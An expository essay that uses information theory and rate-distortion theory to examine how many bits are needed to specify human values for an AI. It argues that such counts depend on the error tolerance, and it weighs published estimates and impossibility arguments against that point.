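# How precisely must human values be specified? Bit counts, tolerance and rate-distortion theory

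## Values, specifications and bits

An AI system that acts for people needs some description of what they want. A long-running argument in AI safety, the study of how advanced AI could go wrong and how to prevent it, is that human values are so complicated that describing them takes a great many bits, and so a system is very unlikely to end up with them unless someone deliberately provides them. People who make this argument often leave out how accurate the description has to be. Rate-distortion theory, the mathematics of compressing data with some loss, is relevant because it relates the length of a description to how much error one will accept.

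### Bits, optimizers and regret

A bit is one halving of the possibilities. Ten yes-or-no questions can identify any whole number from 1 to 1,024 if each answer halves the remaining candidates. Narrowing N equally likely possibilities down to M takes log₂(N/M) bits. The measure goes back to the founding paper of information theory, *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948). Shannon credited the word "bit" to J. W. Tukey and defended the logarithm partly because it adds up the way engineers expect. Adding a relay, a switch with two stable positions, doubles the number of states a device can be in and adds one bit. A decimal digit has ten possible values, so it carries about 3.32 bits.

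The essay *Value is Complex and Fragile* opens with an everyday example that can also illustrate the other terms. A man called Niel asks a virtual assistant in India to find him a bike he can buy that day. She sends him bikes for sale all over the world. Niel explains that it has to be in Oxford, and she sends mostly expensive ones. He asks for a cheap one and gets children's bikes. He asks for one that fits an adult man and gets bikes in need of repair.

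Niel's request is a value specification, which is any description of what an optimizer should prefer. He gave his in words, but a specification can also be computer code, a set of labelled examples or the learned weights of a neural network (the numbers that training adjusts). The optimizer is whatever uses the specification to choose among the options, which here is the assistant. Niel's true values are the standard he would use to judge the bikes if he saw them, and he never states most of that standard. Each of his requests is therefore a proxy, an imperfect specification that the assistant optimizes in place of his true values. The resulting loss is his regret, which is the true value of the best available bike minus the true value of the one she chooses.

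Suppose that 1,024 bikes are for sale, the best is worth 100 points to Niel, and the assistant buys the first bike that fits his request.

| Request so far | Bikes left | Bits supplied | Bike bought | True value | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bike | 1,024 | 0 | On another continent | 0 | 100 |
| … in Oxford | 64 | 4 | New and expensive | 20 | 80 |
| … and cheap | 16 | 6 | Child's bike | 0 | 100 |
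| … and adult-sized | 8 | 7 | Broken | 30 | 70 |
| … and working | 4 | 8 | Sound | 95 | 5 |

Extra bits do not reliably reduce regret here. Asking for a cheap bike adds two bits but leaves Niel worse off, because it moves the choice from a bike he could ride to one he can't. He also never supplies all ten bits needed to single out the best bike. If each of the last four bikes is worth at least 95 points to him, the missing two bits could gain him at most 5 points. Whether he needs eight bits or ten to specify his wishes depends on whether he minds losing up to 5 points.

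Most people could have made a much shorter request. A friend who hears "find me a bike" assumes that it should work, fit and not be made of gold. The friend already has most of the bits, so the request only needs to include the rest. *Value is Complex and Fragile* contrasts this with the Outcome Pump, an imaginary, mindless device that makes some outcomes more probable and others less. A user whose mother is trapped in a burning building tells it to get her out. The gas main explodes and hurls her body clear of the building, which satisfies the request because the request left out nearly everything the user cared about.

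The essay's moral is that no wish smaller than an entire human value system is safe. The bike story doesn't support that strong a claim, since four conditions were enough to make Niel fairly happy. But buying a bike involves few options and few ways to go wrong, while the Outcome Pump can reach outcomes that its user would never think to exclude. How much one has to specify seems to depend a lot on the options available to the optimizer.

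### Complexity and fragility

The argument about AI applies this to everything people care about. *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI-safety organisation, gives a compact version. It argues that a highly capable system could have almost any set of preferences, because intelligence does not bring good values with it (the orthogonality thesis), and that human preferences take a large amount of information to describe. A superintelligence with a randomly generated utility function, a rule that scores every outcome, would therefore almost certainly miss those preferences and do nothing worthwhile by human standards. For example, if an exact specification ran to 1,000 bytes (8,000 bits), a random string of that length would match it with probability 2⁻⁸⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 10²⁴⁰⁸.

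Developers don't pick goals at random, so the safer conclusion is that the bits must come from a source such as programmers, training data or people who keep giving advice. The figure of 2⁻⁸⁰⁰⁰ is also only the chance of an exact match. The chance of a good result could be far higher if a vast number of other strings would have done nearly as well.

Two separate theses are easy to confuse. The first is complexity of value, which LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate took place, defines as the thesis that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. The usual illustration is the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people seem to value for their own sake: life, health, pleasure, truth, beauty, love, a just distribution of goods, freedom, adventure and many more, ending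 in "etc." Few of these look like special cases of the others.

*Complexity of value*, a longer entry on GreaterWrong, illustrates why the list is hard to shorten. In its example, someone tries to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI first proposes filling the universe with tiny learning algorithms that receive high rewards. After some correction, it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a person in a convincing simulation. As in Niel's exchange with his assistant, each correction adds a fact that nobody could have worked out from the earlier ones. The entry contrasts this with finding out what is true, which arguably does have a short core, namely to prefer hypotheses that are simple and that match the evidence. A system that learns this core from some factual questions can then answer very different ones. If values have no such core, good behaviour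 on familiar moral problems is weak evidence about behaviour on unfamiliar ones.

There is also a counting argument for complexity. Most 1,000-byte strings have no shorter description. GreaterWrong puts the share that can be compressed to 990 bytes at under 1 in 1,024, but it is in fact far smaller, below 1 in 10²⁴, because saving ten bytes means saving 80 bits. Human values, however, came from evolution and culture, not a random draw. GreaterWrong treats the argument as a reason for strong initial suspicion of simple formulas and offers no general proof that they all fail.

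Kolmogorov complexity also puts no limit on a program's running time. A fairly short program might in principle find human values by simulating evolution repeatedly until something like humanity appeared. The GreaterWrong entry excludes this by counting only methods that developers could feasibly and acceptably use, and creating and discarding a hundred billion sentient species is neither feasible nor acceptable. The entry also limits its thesis that values are complex to an AI that is complete when its builders finish it and receives no ongoing human advice afterwards.

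The fragility of value thesis concerns specifications that are close to the true values by some measure but not equal to them. According to LessWrong, losing even a small part of the rules that make up human values could lead to results that most people would now find unacceptable. In GreaterWrong's example, a 1,000-byte specification loses 50 bytes, and the AI that follows it may produce 0% of the possible value, where one might have expected 95%. LessWrong and MIRI both compare this to dialing a friend's ten-digit phone number with one digit wrong, which doesn't reach a person who is 90% similar to the friend.

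The number of bits needed to specify something doesn't determine how much error it can tolerate. A ten-digit phone number carries only about 33 bits, but one wrong digit keeps the call from reaching the right person. A digital photograph can take millions of bits, yet changing a few hundred of them may make no visible difference. Showing that human values take many bits to specify would therefore not tell us whether a specification that gets most of those bits right is nearly as good as a perfect one or nearly worthless.

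The phone call only illustrates what fragility would mean. Phone companies do not give similar people similar numbers, so how close two numbers are has no bearing on how similar their owners are. With street addresses, a visitor who gets the house number slightly wrong ends up a few doors away. Whether human values are more like phone numbers or street addresses needs a separate argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky attempted one in the essay *Value is Fragile*, mostly by imagining futures in which one value is missing.

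Some small errors are certainly disastrous. *Formalizing the fragility of values* gives the example of a minus sign in front of an otherwise perfect specification. This is essentially a one-bit change, but an optimizer that follows the result brings about the worst outcome it can reach. The same piece notes that small changes usually have small effects, for instance when a smooth, bowl-shaped function represents the values and the error shifts it only slightly. "Slightly wrong" can therefore describe errors that are equally small as changes to the specification's text but have completely different consequences.

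### Lossless and lossy descriptions

Engineers who store pictures and sound often work with copies that are close to the original but not exact. Lossless compression, by contrast, shrinks a file while keeping enough information to rebuild the original exactly. For example, the file can hold "200 red dots" instead of "red dot" two hundred times. People use lossless compression for text and bank records, where one wrong character may matter. It can shrink a file only until the repetition and pattern are gone, because any further reduction would lose information.

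Lossy compression discards detail permanently and can go well below that floor. A JPEG encoder, the usual tool for photographs on the web, cuts a picture into small blocks, rewrites each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and then rounds the numbers that describe the mixture. Many of the fine patterns round to zero. The eye is poor at judging their exact strength, so quite a lot can disappear before anyone notices. How coarsely to round is up to the user. Here is one colour photograph of 73,242 pixels at several settings:

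| Version | Size in bytes | Reduction | What a viewer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 219,726 | none | The original |
| Highest JPEG quality | 81,447 | 2.7 to 1 | Extremely minor flaws |
| High | 14,679 | 15 to 1 | First visible traces of the blocks |
| Medium | 9,407 | 23 to 1 | Stronger flaws, main content intact |
| Low | 4,787 | 46 to 1 | Obvious block edges |
| Lowest | 1,523 | 144 to 1 | Leaves nearly unrecognizable |

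The number of bytes a photograph needs depends on how good it has to look and what it will be used for. The medium version uses about 4% of the original storage and would be fine for many purposes. But flaws that a person would ignore can become serious when software processes the file, for example to detect edges, because the processing may amplify them. A doctor reading a scan may also need more detail than someone looking at a holiday snapshot.

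Shannon described the basic problem of communication as reproducing a message "either exactly or approximately". Kolmogorov complexity concerns exact reproduction. It is the length of the shortest program that outputs the object perfectly, so the complexity of human values in this sense is the length of their shortest exact description. An AI's builders might be able to use a much shorter, approximate description, but not if values are so fragile that even a small error ruins the result. Any bit count for human values therefore depends on how accurately they must be reproduced.

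It also matters what "human values" means. The phrase may refer to what one person wants now, what a whole population wants with all its disagreements, or what people would want after thinking it over with better information. There's no reason to expect descriptions of these to be the same length. A population's values might need a longer description than one person's because people differ, or a shorter one if only the values they share count. Reflection could also make the description longer or shorter. MIRI's thesis is that it stays long even for idealized preferences in reflective equilibrium, the state in which someone's principles and particular judgments no longer conflict. According to LessWrong, one can coherently suppose otherwise, because it may be that only some of the things people value matter morally and that those few are simple to state. According to GreaterWrong, nobody can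 definitively establish the complexity of value without first settling on a standard of this kind.

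## Why a bit count is undefined without a tolerance

Suppose someone cares about both privacy and safety, and a single number between 0 and 1 gives the weight of privacy when they conflict. A programmer who knows nothing about this number can guess 0.5, which takes no bits and is off by at most 0.5. With seven bits, the programmer can specify which of 128 equal slices of the range contains the number, and the middle of that slice is within 0.004 of the true weight. But if the true weight is a number like 0.73164…, with digits that go on forever without a pattern, no finite number of bits can state it exactly.

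So the weight has no bit count of its own. It has one count for an error of 0.5 and another for an error of 0.004. The same reasoning applies to human values as a whole:

1. Human values include quantities that come in degrees, such as the weight of privacy against safety.
2. An exact statement of such a quantity generally takes infinitely many bits.
3. A vague enough statement takes almost none.
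4. Every count in between leaves some error.
5. So the claim that human values take N bits, for any finite N, presupposes an answer to how much error is acceptable.

Shannon made much the same argument in 1948 about continuous signals such as speech. Exact transmission would need a channel of infinite capacity, but he wrote that engineers only want transmission "to within a certain tolerance".

The first premise is the easiest to deny, because values may be discrete if a brain has only finitely many distinguishable states. An exact description would then be finite, but its length would be the bit count only for a tolerance of zero, and anyone willing to accept a small error might need far fewer bits. The second premise has exceptions. A weight of exactly 1/3 has endless binary digits, yet a very short program can generate them. There's no obvious reason to expect that short programs could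 also generate the weights people put on things.

### The rate-distortion function and its three inputs

Shannon's 1948 paper only sketched how to count bits when some error is acceptable. Shannon (1959), in *Coding Theorems for a Discrete Source With a Fidelity Criterion*, worked the idea out in detail for messages made of separate symbols. Let X be the true values and Y the proxy that someone writes down to represent them. The distortion d(X,Y) is a number for how bad it is to use Y in place of X. The mutual information I(X;Y) is the average number of bits by which seeing Y reduces one's uncertainty about X. The rate-distortion function is then

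R(D) = the minimum of I(X;Y), subject to the average of d(X,Y) being at most D.

To find R(D), one considers every possible rule for turning true values into proxies, discards the rules whose average distortion exceeds D, and picks the remaining rule whose proxies carry the fewest bits about the true values. Shannon proved that no encoding can use fewer than R(D) bits per message and keep the average distortion within D, and that encodings of long enough runs of messages can get as close to R(D) as one likes. The second part is less useful for values, because AI developers may have only one message to send, and a single message can need somewhat more than R(D) bits.

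The definition has three inputs, and changing any of them changes the answer. Suppose that value systems differ only in their answers to 100 yes-or-no questions, and that the answers to different questions are independent. The standard formula for this case gives the following counts:

| Source: how people answer | Distortion: what counts as error | Tolerance: average error | Bits needed |
|---|---|---|---|
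| Yes and no equally likely | Share of all 100 answers wrong | 0% | 100 |
| Yes and no equally likely | Share of all 100 answers wrong | 5% | 71 |
| 90% say yes to each question | Share of all 100 answers wrong | 5% | 18 |
| 90% say yes to each question | Share of all 100 answers wrong | 10% | 0 |
| Yes and no equally likely | Share wrong among the 10 questions that matter | 5% | 7 |

In the fourth row, the proxy answers yes to every question. It carries no information about the particular person, but because answers from this source are yes about 90% of the time, it gets only about 10% of them wrong on average, which is just acceptable. A developer who already knows what people are generally like starts with a source of this kind, and so needs far fewer bits than someone who treats every possible set of answers as equally likely.

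People arguing about the size of human values leave the third column blank most often, though they often leave the second blank too. Shannon placed few restrictions on the distortion measure. It doesn't have to be symmetric, so mistaking a poison for a food can count as much worse than the reverse.

### Specifications that pass or fail

Sometimes the only question is whether an outcome is acceptable, so the distortion is 0 if a proxy passes and 1 if it fails. Suppose any one proxy would pass for at most a share p of the value systems in the source. A specification that is certain to pass must then carry at least log₂(1/p) bits. As with Niel's bikes, this is because reading the proxy narrows the true values to a set that had a probability of at most p beforehand, and narrowing the possibilities to a share p takes log₂(1/p) bits.

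If half of the source is acceptable, the minimum is one bit. If one in a million is acceptable, it is about 20 bits, roughly the information in a six-digit PIN. In the earlier example, a random string had a 2⁻⁸⁰⁰⁰ chance of exactly matching the 1,000-byte specification. If 2⁷⁹⁸⁰ of the 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible strings were good enough, only about one in a million would be acceptable, but the minimum would still fall from 8,000 bits to 20.

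Nobody knows what p is for human values, and it depends heavily on the source. The acceptable share of random strings may be extremely small, while the acceptable share of the goals a system might pick up from human writing could be much larger. The formula also gives only a minimum. Reaching it requires a set of proxies that covers the whole source with little overlap, and such a set may not exist.

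Accepting some risk of failure lowers the minimum number of bits, though not by much at first. With p at one in a million, a specification that allows a 10% chance of an unacceptable outcome still needs about 17.5 bits, 2.5 fewer than one that allows no chance of failure.

### Average and worst-case tolerance

R(D) limits the average distortion. An average loss of 1% could mean that everyone's outcome is 1% worse than it might have been, or that 99 cases in a hundred go perfectly and the remaining one loses everything. Both satisfy the constraint equally well.

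The severity of the second possibility depends on what the source represents. If it represents the differences among eight billion people, a total loss in one case in a hundred means the AI disregards everything 80 million people care about. If it represents a developer's uncertainty about one set of values that all of humanity will have to live with, it means a 1% chance of losing everything. Many people who would accept a guaranteed loss of 1% would refuse that gamble.

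Shannon used averages because he assumed that one could judge a communication system from a long sample of its output, and that a longer sample would bring the judgment closer to the true average. Averaging is sensible for a telephone line that carries thousands of words, where one garbled word matters little, but much less so for a choice that happens once and can't be undone.

A worst-case tolerance requires the distortion to stay below D for every value system in the source, which can take many more bits than an average tolerance. In the example with 100 questions, where 90% of people say yes to each, an average error of 10% took no bits. But the all-yes proxy would be wrong on every question for a person who says no to everything. Guaranteeing at most ten wrong answers for every person takes at least 56 bits, because each proxy is within ten answers of only a tiny fraction of the 2¹⁰⁰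 possible sets of answers.

There are standards in between. An appendix to the 1948 paper counts the representative signals needed for all signals, except a set of small probability δ, to lie within a distance ε of a representative. Applied to values, this standard needs two tolerances, one for how much error is acceptable and one for how often the proxy may exceed it. Someone who says that an AI's values should be "99% right" could mean any of these standards.

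### Kolmogorov complexity with errors allowed

One could object that all of this requires a source, while the thesis that values are complex is about Kolmogorov complexity, which an object has whether or not it was drawn from a probability distribution. The objection has some force, since it's unclear what distribution human values come from. De Rooij and Vitányi raise a similar problem for ordinary data in *Approximating Rate-Distortion Graphs of Individual Data*. They doubt that the files people compress all come from one distribution, and add that even if there were a true distribution, it would often be extremely hard to work out.

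But removing the source doesn't remove the other two inputs. Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity*, study a version of the rate-distortion function for a single object x:

r_x(δ) = the length of the shortest program that outputs some y with d(x,y) at most δ.

If only a perfect copy of x has zero distortion, then r_x(0), the first point on the curve r_x, is the ordinary Kolmogorov complexity of x. If human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, the curve starts high, but it could still fall quickly or slowly as the tolerance increases.

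The rest of the curve can't be worked out from its starting point. Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that the curves of individual objects can take a very wide range of shapes, and they describe one strange case. Scaled to a string of a million bits, an exact description takes roughly 730,000 bits. A description with one-sixth of the string's bits wrong takes only about 82,000. Allowing yet more errors then saves almost nothing until a third of the bits are wrong. Other strings with the same exact complexity have quite different curves. (If one averages over many objects from a source, the curves do come back into line with Shannon's function.)

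A second example in the same paper suggests why the exact count might be the wrong one to want. The researchers added random specks to a simple picture of a cross. Reproducing the noisy picture exactly took about 3,100 bits, most of which described the specks. The best approximation of the noisy picture at about 250 bits differed from the original clean cross by only three pixels. An exact description of a person's present preferences would likewise have to record any passing moods and accidents of upbringing that the person wouldn't endorse.

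Choosing what the program may take for granted also reintroduces something like a source. De Rooij and Vitányi let the sender and receiver share background knowledge, such as a common language or the fact that grass is green, and count only the bits the sender must add. They used this approach to correct spelling errors in a text, which they found impractical without such knowledge. An AI that has already learned a great deal about people is in a similar position to the friend who needs only to hear "find me a bike".

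### Agents that settle for good enough

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, have worked out cases in which a nearly optimal choice takes far fewer bits than the best one. The simplest are bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, without knowing in advance how much reward each gives.

Russo and Van Roy (2018), in *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning*, consider an enormous number of arms, each with a fixed payoff drawn at random between 0 and 1. Identifying the best of K arms takes log₂(K) bits, which is about 20 bits for a million arms and grows without limit as K does. An agent that will accept any arm within 0.01 of the best needs only about 8.1 bits to identify the first such arm, however many arms there are. With a million arms, the difference in time is much larger. The agent can expect to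 find a good enough arm in about 100 tries, but after 100 tries it has at most a one in 10,000 chance of having tried the best.

They compare Thompson sampling, a popular method, with their alternative, satisficing Thompson sampling. Thompson sampling picks each arm with the probability that it is the best. When there are vastly more arms than turns, it keeps trying new ones because a better arm almost certainly remains untried. The satisficing version aims for an arm that is good enough. If each turn counts 0.9999 times as much as the one before, the expected total regret is 5,000 for ordinary Thompson sampling and at most 100 for the satisficing version.

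Russo and Van Roy then define a rate-distortion function with regret as the distortion. It gives the minimum number of bits an agent needs about the payoffs to choose an action with an average regret of at most D. This number can be small even when identifying the best action would take infinitely many bits. They also point out that a learning agent has to find its bits, and some are much harder to find than others, whereas in communication every bit is equally hard to send. Facts about what people want probably vary in the same way, since some can be learned by asking a single question, while others emerge only after something has gone wrong.

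The agent's designer can leave the choice of a good-enough action to an algorithm. *The Value of Information When Deciding What to Learn* (Arumugam and Van Roy, 2021) calls whatever an agent is trying to find out its "learning target". An agent that identified its whole environment could usually work out the best behaviour, but identifying a rich environment may take a huge or even infinite number of bits. The paper's algorithm uses rate-distortion theory to calculate a target that requires fewer bits, and revises it as the agent learns. The designer sets a single number for how to trade performance against bits.

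*On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues, 2022) surveys an extension to problems in which actions also change the agent's situation. The bound on regret has two parts, one that grows with R(D), the number of bits the agent has to learn, and one that grows with the square root of the tolerance D. Setting D to zero removes the second part but maximizes the first.

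*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load* (Arumugam, Ho et al., 2023) simulates an agent that faces a penalty for each bit of information it uses, instead of a fixed tolerance. The agent has uncertain beliefs about three arms, with expected payoffs of −1, 0 and 1. When the penalty is low, it behaves like ordinary Thompson sampling and tries all three. As the penalty rises, it drops the worst arm, then the middle one, until it only plays the third. At very high penalties it picks at random. Picking at random can't really be optimal, because always playing the third arm also uses no bits about the actual payoffs and has a higher expected reward. It probably happens because the algorithm stops after a limited number of steps. As with the 100 questions, a choice that uses zero bits can still be fairly good if the prior beliefs are good.

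These results show that finding a good enough option can take far fewer bits than finding the best one, but the saving depends on how common good options are. In the problem with many arms, 1% of them are within 0.01 of the best. If instead one arm in a million gave a reward of 1 and the rest gave nothing, an agent would have to find that arm to get any reward, so settling for less than the best would save no bits. Someone who thinks that value is fragile can reply that good futures are like that one arm. Bandit agents also see their rewards, whereas an AI with the wrong proxy may get no signal of the error.

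### What published counts assume

One of the few attempts to put a number on human values is Dearnaley's *Kolomogorov complexity of human values*, which arrives at somewhere between 10⁸ and 10¹² bytes. The range covers a factor of ten thousand, partly because it combines several estimates that have different standards of success:

| Basis of the estimate | Size | What the description has to achieve |
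|---|---|---|
| Genomes of humans and their crops | About 10 gigabytes | Values to arbitrary precision, by simulating whole societies with unlimited computing |
| 100 thick books on each of 100 subjects | 100 gigabytes to 1 terabyte | An AI that people could trust to cure cancer at a cost they would accept |
| 20 thick books on zookeeping and veterinary medicine | 100 megabytes to 1 gigabyte | A life like that of a zoo animal, with a good chance of improvement |
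| What parents have learned about raising children | About 100 megabytes | Raising children reasonably well |

The strictest standard doesn't have the largest count. Arbitrary precision takes about 10 gigabytes, while a merely trustworthy AI takes at least ten times that, because the first estimate assumes a computer that can simulate human societies and the second assumes one that needs everything spelled out. The 100-megabyte parenting estimate also excludes the size of the language model that Dearnaley gives the AI to stand in for human parents' instinctive sense of how other people will react.

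Dearnaley is clearer than most about the tolerance. He asks how much information would give an AI a reasonable chance of surviving its early mistakes and then improving its understanding of people, and he suggests that a final, accurate model of human values might be "truly vast". So 10⁸ to 10¹² bytes isn't an estimate of how complex human values are in the LessWrong sense, and a critic who finds it too low may have a stricter standard in mind. Dearnaley also guesses that getting 99% or 99.9% of the material right would probably be enough if the errors weren't in the fundamentals, but those percentages are shares of the text, not of the value.

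LessWrong's complexity thesis gives no bit count, and its tolerance is zero because it concerns exact descriptions. GreaterWrong's 1,000-byte specification is an illustration, not an estimate. Its tolerance is also close to zero, because losing 50 of the bytes may destroy all of the value. If so, accepting a loss of 5% or even 50% of the value would barely shorten the description, but this sensitivity to missing bytes is only an assumption of the example.

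### Does an impossibility proof settle the matter?

In *What is Harm?*, Young (2025) argues that nobody can completely specify harm for an AI. The central theorem compares H(O), the entropy of the true classification of situations as harmful or harmless, with I(O;I), the mutual information between that classification and the system's specification. H(O) is the average number of bits needed to determine whether a situation is harmful. According to the theorem, I(O;I) is always less than H(O), so some uncertainty about harm always remains.

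In the proof, Young argues that because harm is external to the specification, it must contain information that the specification lacks. This doesn't follow, even if the premise is true. For example, a note that records the result of a coin toss is external to the coin but still contains the whole bit. Young may well be right that no specification will ever capture harm completely, but the proof doesn't establish this.

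Even if the theorem is true, it rules out only a specification with no remaining uncertainty, which is the D = 0 case of R(D). The paper has no distortion measure or tolerance, so the theorem applies equally to a specification that misclassifies half of all situations and to one that misclassifies a single trivial situation in a trillion. Young nonetheless concludes that even a "near-complete" specification is impossible. That conclusion would need a proof that the error stays above some positive amount, and the paper doesn't give one.

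Young's medical triage example can be restated in terms of tolerance. H(O) is 0.8 bits per decision, and the system's specification captures 0.4 of them. Young correctly takes the missing 0.4 bits as evidence against perfect alignment. These figures imply that the system gets at least 8% of the decisions wrong, and at most 20% if it uses its information as well as possible. Always giving the more common answer would be wrong about 24% of the time. Whether an error rate of 8% is acceptable depends on what the errors are, and the shortfall would be 0.4 bits whether the system misjudged sprained ankles or heart attacks. Young acknowledges that the framework treats harm as all or nothing and could be extended to degrees of harm.

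The triage discussion contains the start of an argument about larger errors. People disagree about whether treating five moderately injured patients or one severely injured patient minimizes harm. If 70% favour treating the five and 30% favour treating the one, any single decision goes against at least 30% of them. This is a lower limit on distortion, but it comes from having to make one decision for people who disagree. Extra bits in the specification can't remove it, even if they give the AI perfect knowledge of everyone's values.

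Young also considers the objection that doctors make life-and-death decisions without a complete definition of harm, and replies that AI systems may act faster, at a larger scale and in every domain at once. Those are reasons to want a smaller tolerance for an AI than for a doctor, but they don't show that the tolerance has to be zero.

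## How the bits grow as the tolerance shrinks

A stricter tolerance may require a few extra bits or an impossible number of them, depending on how steeply R(D), the fewest bits that keep the average distortion within D, rises as D falls. Nobody knows this curve for human values, but mathematicians have worked it out for several kinds of object that values might resemble, such as a list of weights, an arbitrary smooth function, or one choice among alternatives that have nothing in common.

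### Weights on a known list

Suppose everyone agrees on what matters and how to add it up, and the only open question is how much weight each consideration gets. Suppose also that each weight comes from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with variance σ², and that distortion is the squared error. Each weight then needs

R(D) = ½ log₂(σ²/D) bits.

If the allowed mean squared error D is at least the variance σ² of the weights, the weights need no bits, because guessing their average is accurate enough. For smaller D, the typical error is the square root of D, so halving it divides D by four and adds ½ log₂ 4 = 1 bit per weight.

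Specifying 100 independent weights with σ = 1 to within a typical error of 0.5 takes 100 bits. Reducing the error to 0.1 brings the total to about 332 bits, and 0.01 brings it to about 664. Each further tenfold reduction adds about 332 bits, so even an error of one in a million takes only about 2,000 bits, or about 250 characters of plain text.

Weights that don't follow a bell curve need at most this many bits, because the Gaussian needs the most bits under squared error among sources with the same variance. *Deep Neural Network Approximation Theory* (Elbrächter, Perekrestenko and colleagues, 2019) counts bits for a worst-case tolerance, without assuming a probability distribution. For d parameters and a largest allowed error of ε, the count again grows as d·log₂(1/ε).

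Human values would have this shape only if someone knew the full list of considerations and the formula that combines them, and if a small error in a weight caused only a small loss. Writing down the list and the formula also takes bits, but the number of bits doesn't depend on how accurate the weights have to be.

### An unknown smooth function

Now suppose nobody knows the formula. A situation has d features, each scaled from 0 to 1, and its value can depend on them in any way, as long as it never changes faster than some fixed rate. Mathematicians call such functions Lipschitz. The specification must give every situation's value to within ε.

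Dutta (2018), in *Covering numbers for bounded variation functions*, credits Kolmogorov and Tikhomirov with introducing the standard way to count the bits. The covering number is the size of the smallest collection of functions such that every function in the class is within ε of some member of the collection. Its logarithm is the number of bits needed to name a member. For Lipschitz functions of d variables, the number of bits grows roughly as (1/ε)ᵈ, so halving ε multiplies the number of bits by roughly 2ᵈ.

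*Operator Learning of Lipschitz Operators* (2024) gives a short argument for why the count is so high. Dividing the space of situations into cells about as wide as the tolerance gives around (1/ε)ᵈ cells. In each cell, the value function may or may not have a small bump, regardless of what it does elsewhere. With N cells there are 2ᴺ possible patterns of bumps, and any two differ noticeably somewhere, so a description needs about one bit per cell. This also explains the contrast with weights, since locating a single point in the space takes about d·log₂(1/ε) bits, while assigning a value to every point takes exponentially more.

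With three features, an error of 0.1 takes on the order of 1,000 bits and an error of 0.05 takes 8,000. With ten features, the same errors take 10¹⁰ and 10¹³ bits, and 10¹³ is around the top of Dearnaley's range for human values. With twenty features, an error of 0.1 takes 10²⁰ bits. A human brain has perhaps 10¹⁵ connections between nerve cells, so nobody could hold values this arbitrary. If people's values depend on twenty or more features, they must have some structure that lets them be described in fewer bits.

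Structure in the value function can greatly reduce the number of bits needed. Dutta reports that for convex functions the exponent is half as large if the error is averaged over situations. The same count applies to concave functions, which roughly describe diminishing returns. With ten features and an error of 0.05, this would reduce 10¹³ bits to about 3 million. If the features don't interact, so that total value is a sum of ten separate curves, each curve has to be accurate to 0.005 and takes about 200 bits, for a total of 2,000.

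Requiring accuracy only in typical situations also reduces the number of bits needed. *Entropy and Learning of Lipschitz Functions under Log-Concave Measures* (2025) approximates Lipschitz functions with simple polynomials and measures the error as an average under a probability distribution. For a fixed error, the number of bits then grows as a power of the number of features instead of exponentially, but that power rises steeply as the error shrinks.

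Human values would take many bits to specify if considerations interacted in ways that nobody could predict. For example, the worth of someone's privacy might depend on the combination of their age, health, wealth and a dozen other things, with no rule that carried over from one combination to another.

### Well-separated alternatives

The curve has a different shape if values are like phone numbers, where one wrong digit makes the whole number useless. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely value profiles, and the ideal policy for each is worthless for all the others. A message of b bits can pick out at most 2ᵇ profiles, so the chance of ending up with the right one is at most 2ᵇ⁻¹⁰⁰. That is about one in 10¹⁵ with 50 bits, one in 1,000 with 90 bits and one in two with 99. No code does well until the message is nearly complete. Tolerance hardly matters, since accepting a 50% chance of total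 failure shortens the message by only one bit.

R(D) is only about 50 bits at a 50% failure rate because it is an average. A sender with many profiles to convey could describe half of them in full and skip the rest. The average is little help when there is only one set of human values to convey.

The table compares the shapes. "Error" means the typical error in a weight, the largest error in the value of any situation, or the chance of picking the wrong alternative. The counts for functions are only orders of magnitude.

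| Error allowed | 100 weights | Function of 3 features | Function of 10 features | 2¹⁰⁰ separated alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 100 bits | 8 bits | 1,000 bits | 99 bits |
| 1/4 | 200 | 64 | 1 million | 99.6 |
| 1/8 | 300 | 500 | 1 billion | 99.8 |
| 1/16 | 400 | 4,000 | 1 trillion | 99.9 |

Human values would look like the last column only if a future that was ideal by one profile's standards were worthless by every other profile's, however similar. That seems implausible for the relative weight of privacy and safety, but more plausible for a question like which beings count morally at all. Real values could easily mix the shapes, with a few all-or-nothing questions that a specification has to get right before accuracy in the weights matters.

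### A floor on risk when feedback is limited

*The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) applies this kind of reasoning to AI by treating human feedback as a channel with two stages. People turn their values into judgments, then express those judgments as ratings or comparisons. Each stage loses information, so the feedback carries at most C bits about the values, where C is the smaller of the two stages' capacities.

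Cao considers M separated value profiles. Whatever the AI does, its action suits at most one profile, and under any other it causes a loss of at least L, on a scale where the worst loss is 1. The lower limit on risk (the average loss) follows in five steps:

1. If all M profiles are equally likely, there are log₂ M bits of uncertainty to begin with.
2. The feedback removes at most C of them, so at least log₂ M − C remain on average.
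3. Let P be the probability that the AI settles on the wrong profile. Someone who knew the truth could clear up everything that remained by stating whether the AI was right, which takes at most one bit, and naming the correct profile if it wasn't, which takes at most log₂ M bits. That comes to at most 1 + P·log₂ M bits on average.
4. So 1 + P·log₂ M must be at least log₂ M − C, which means that P is at least 1 − (C + 1)/log₂ M. This is Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory.
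5. Every wrong choice costs at least L, so the risk is at least L × (1 − (C + 1)/log₂ M).

With 2¹⁰⁰ profiles, 50 bits of feedback and L = 1, the risk is at least 1 − 51/100 = 0.49. Getting the risk down to 0.1 would take at least 89 bits of feedback. If acting on the wrong profile causes a loss of only 0.1, the risk with 50 bits is at least 0.049.

The lower bound of 0.49 on the probability of error is much weaker than the near-certain failure of a 50-bit message in the previous example because C is an average. A channel that reveals the whole profile half the time and nothing otherwise also carries 50 bits on average, and it fails only half the time. But if the feedback can take only 2⁵⁰ different values, the AI picks the wrong profile with probability at least 1 − 2⁻⁵⁰. *A strong converse bound for multiple hypothesis testing* (2017) proves results of this stronger kind for three statistical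 estimation problems. Where Fano's inequality shows that the probability of error stays above some constant, the stronger bound shows that it approaches 1 as the problem grows.

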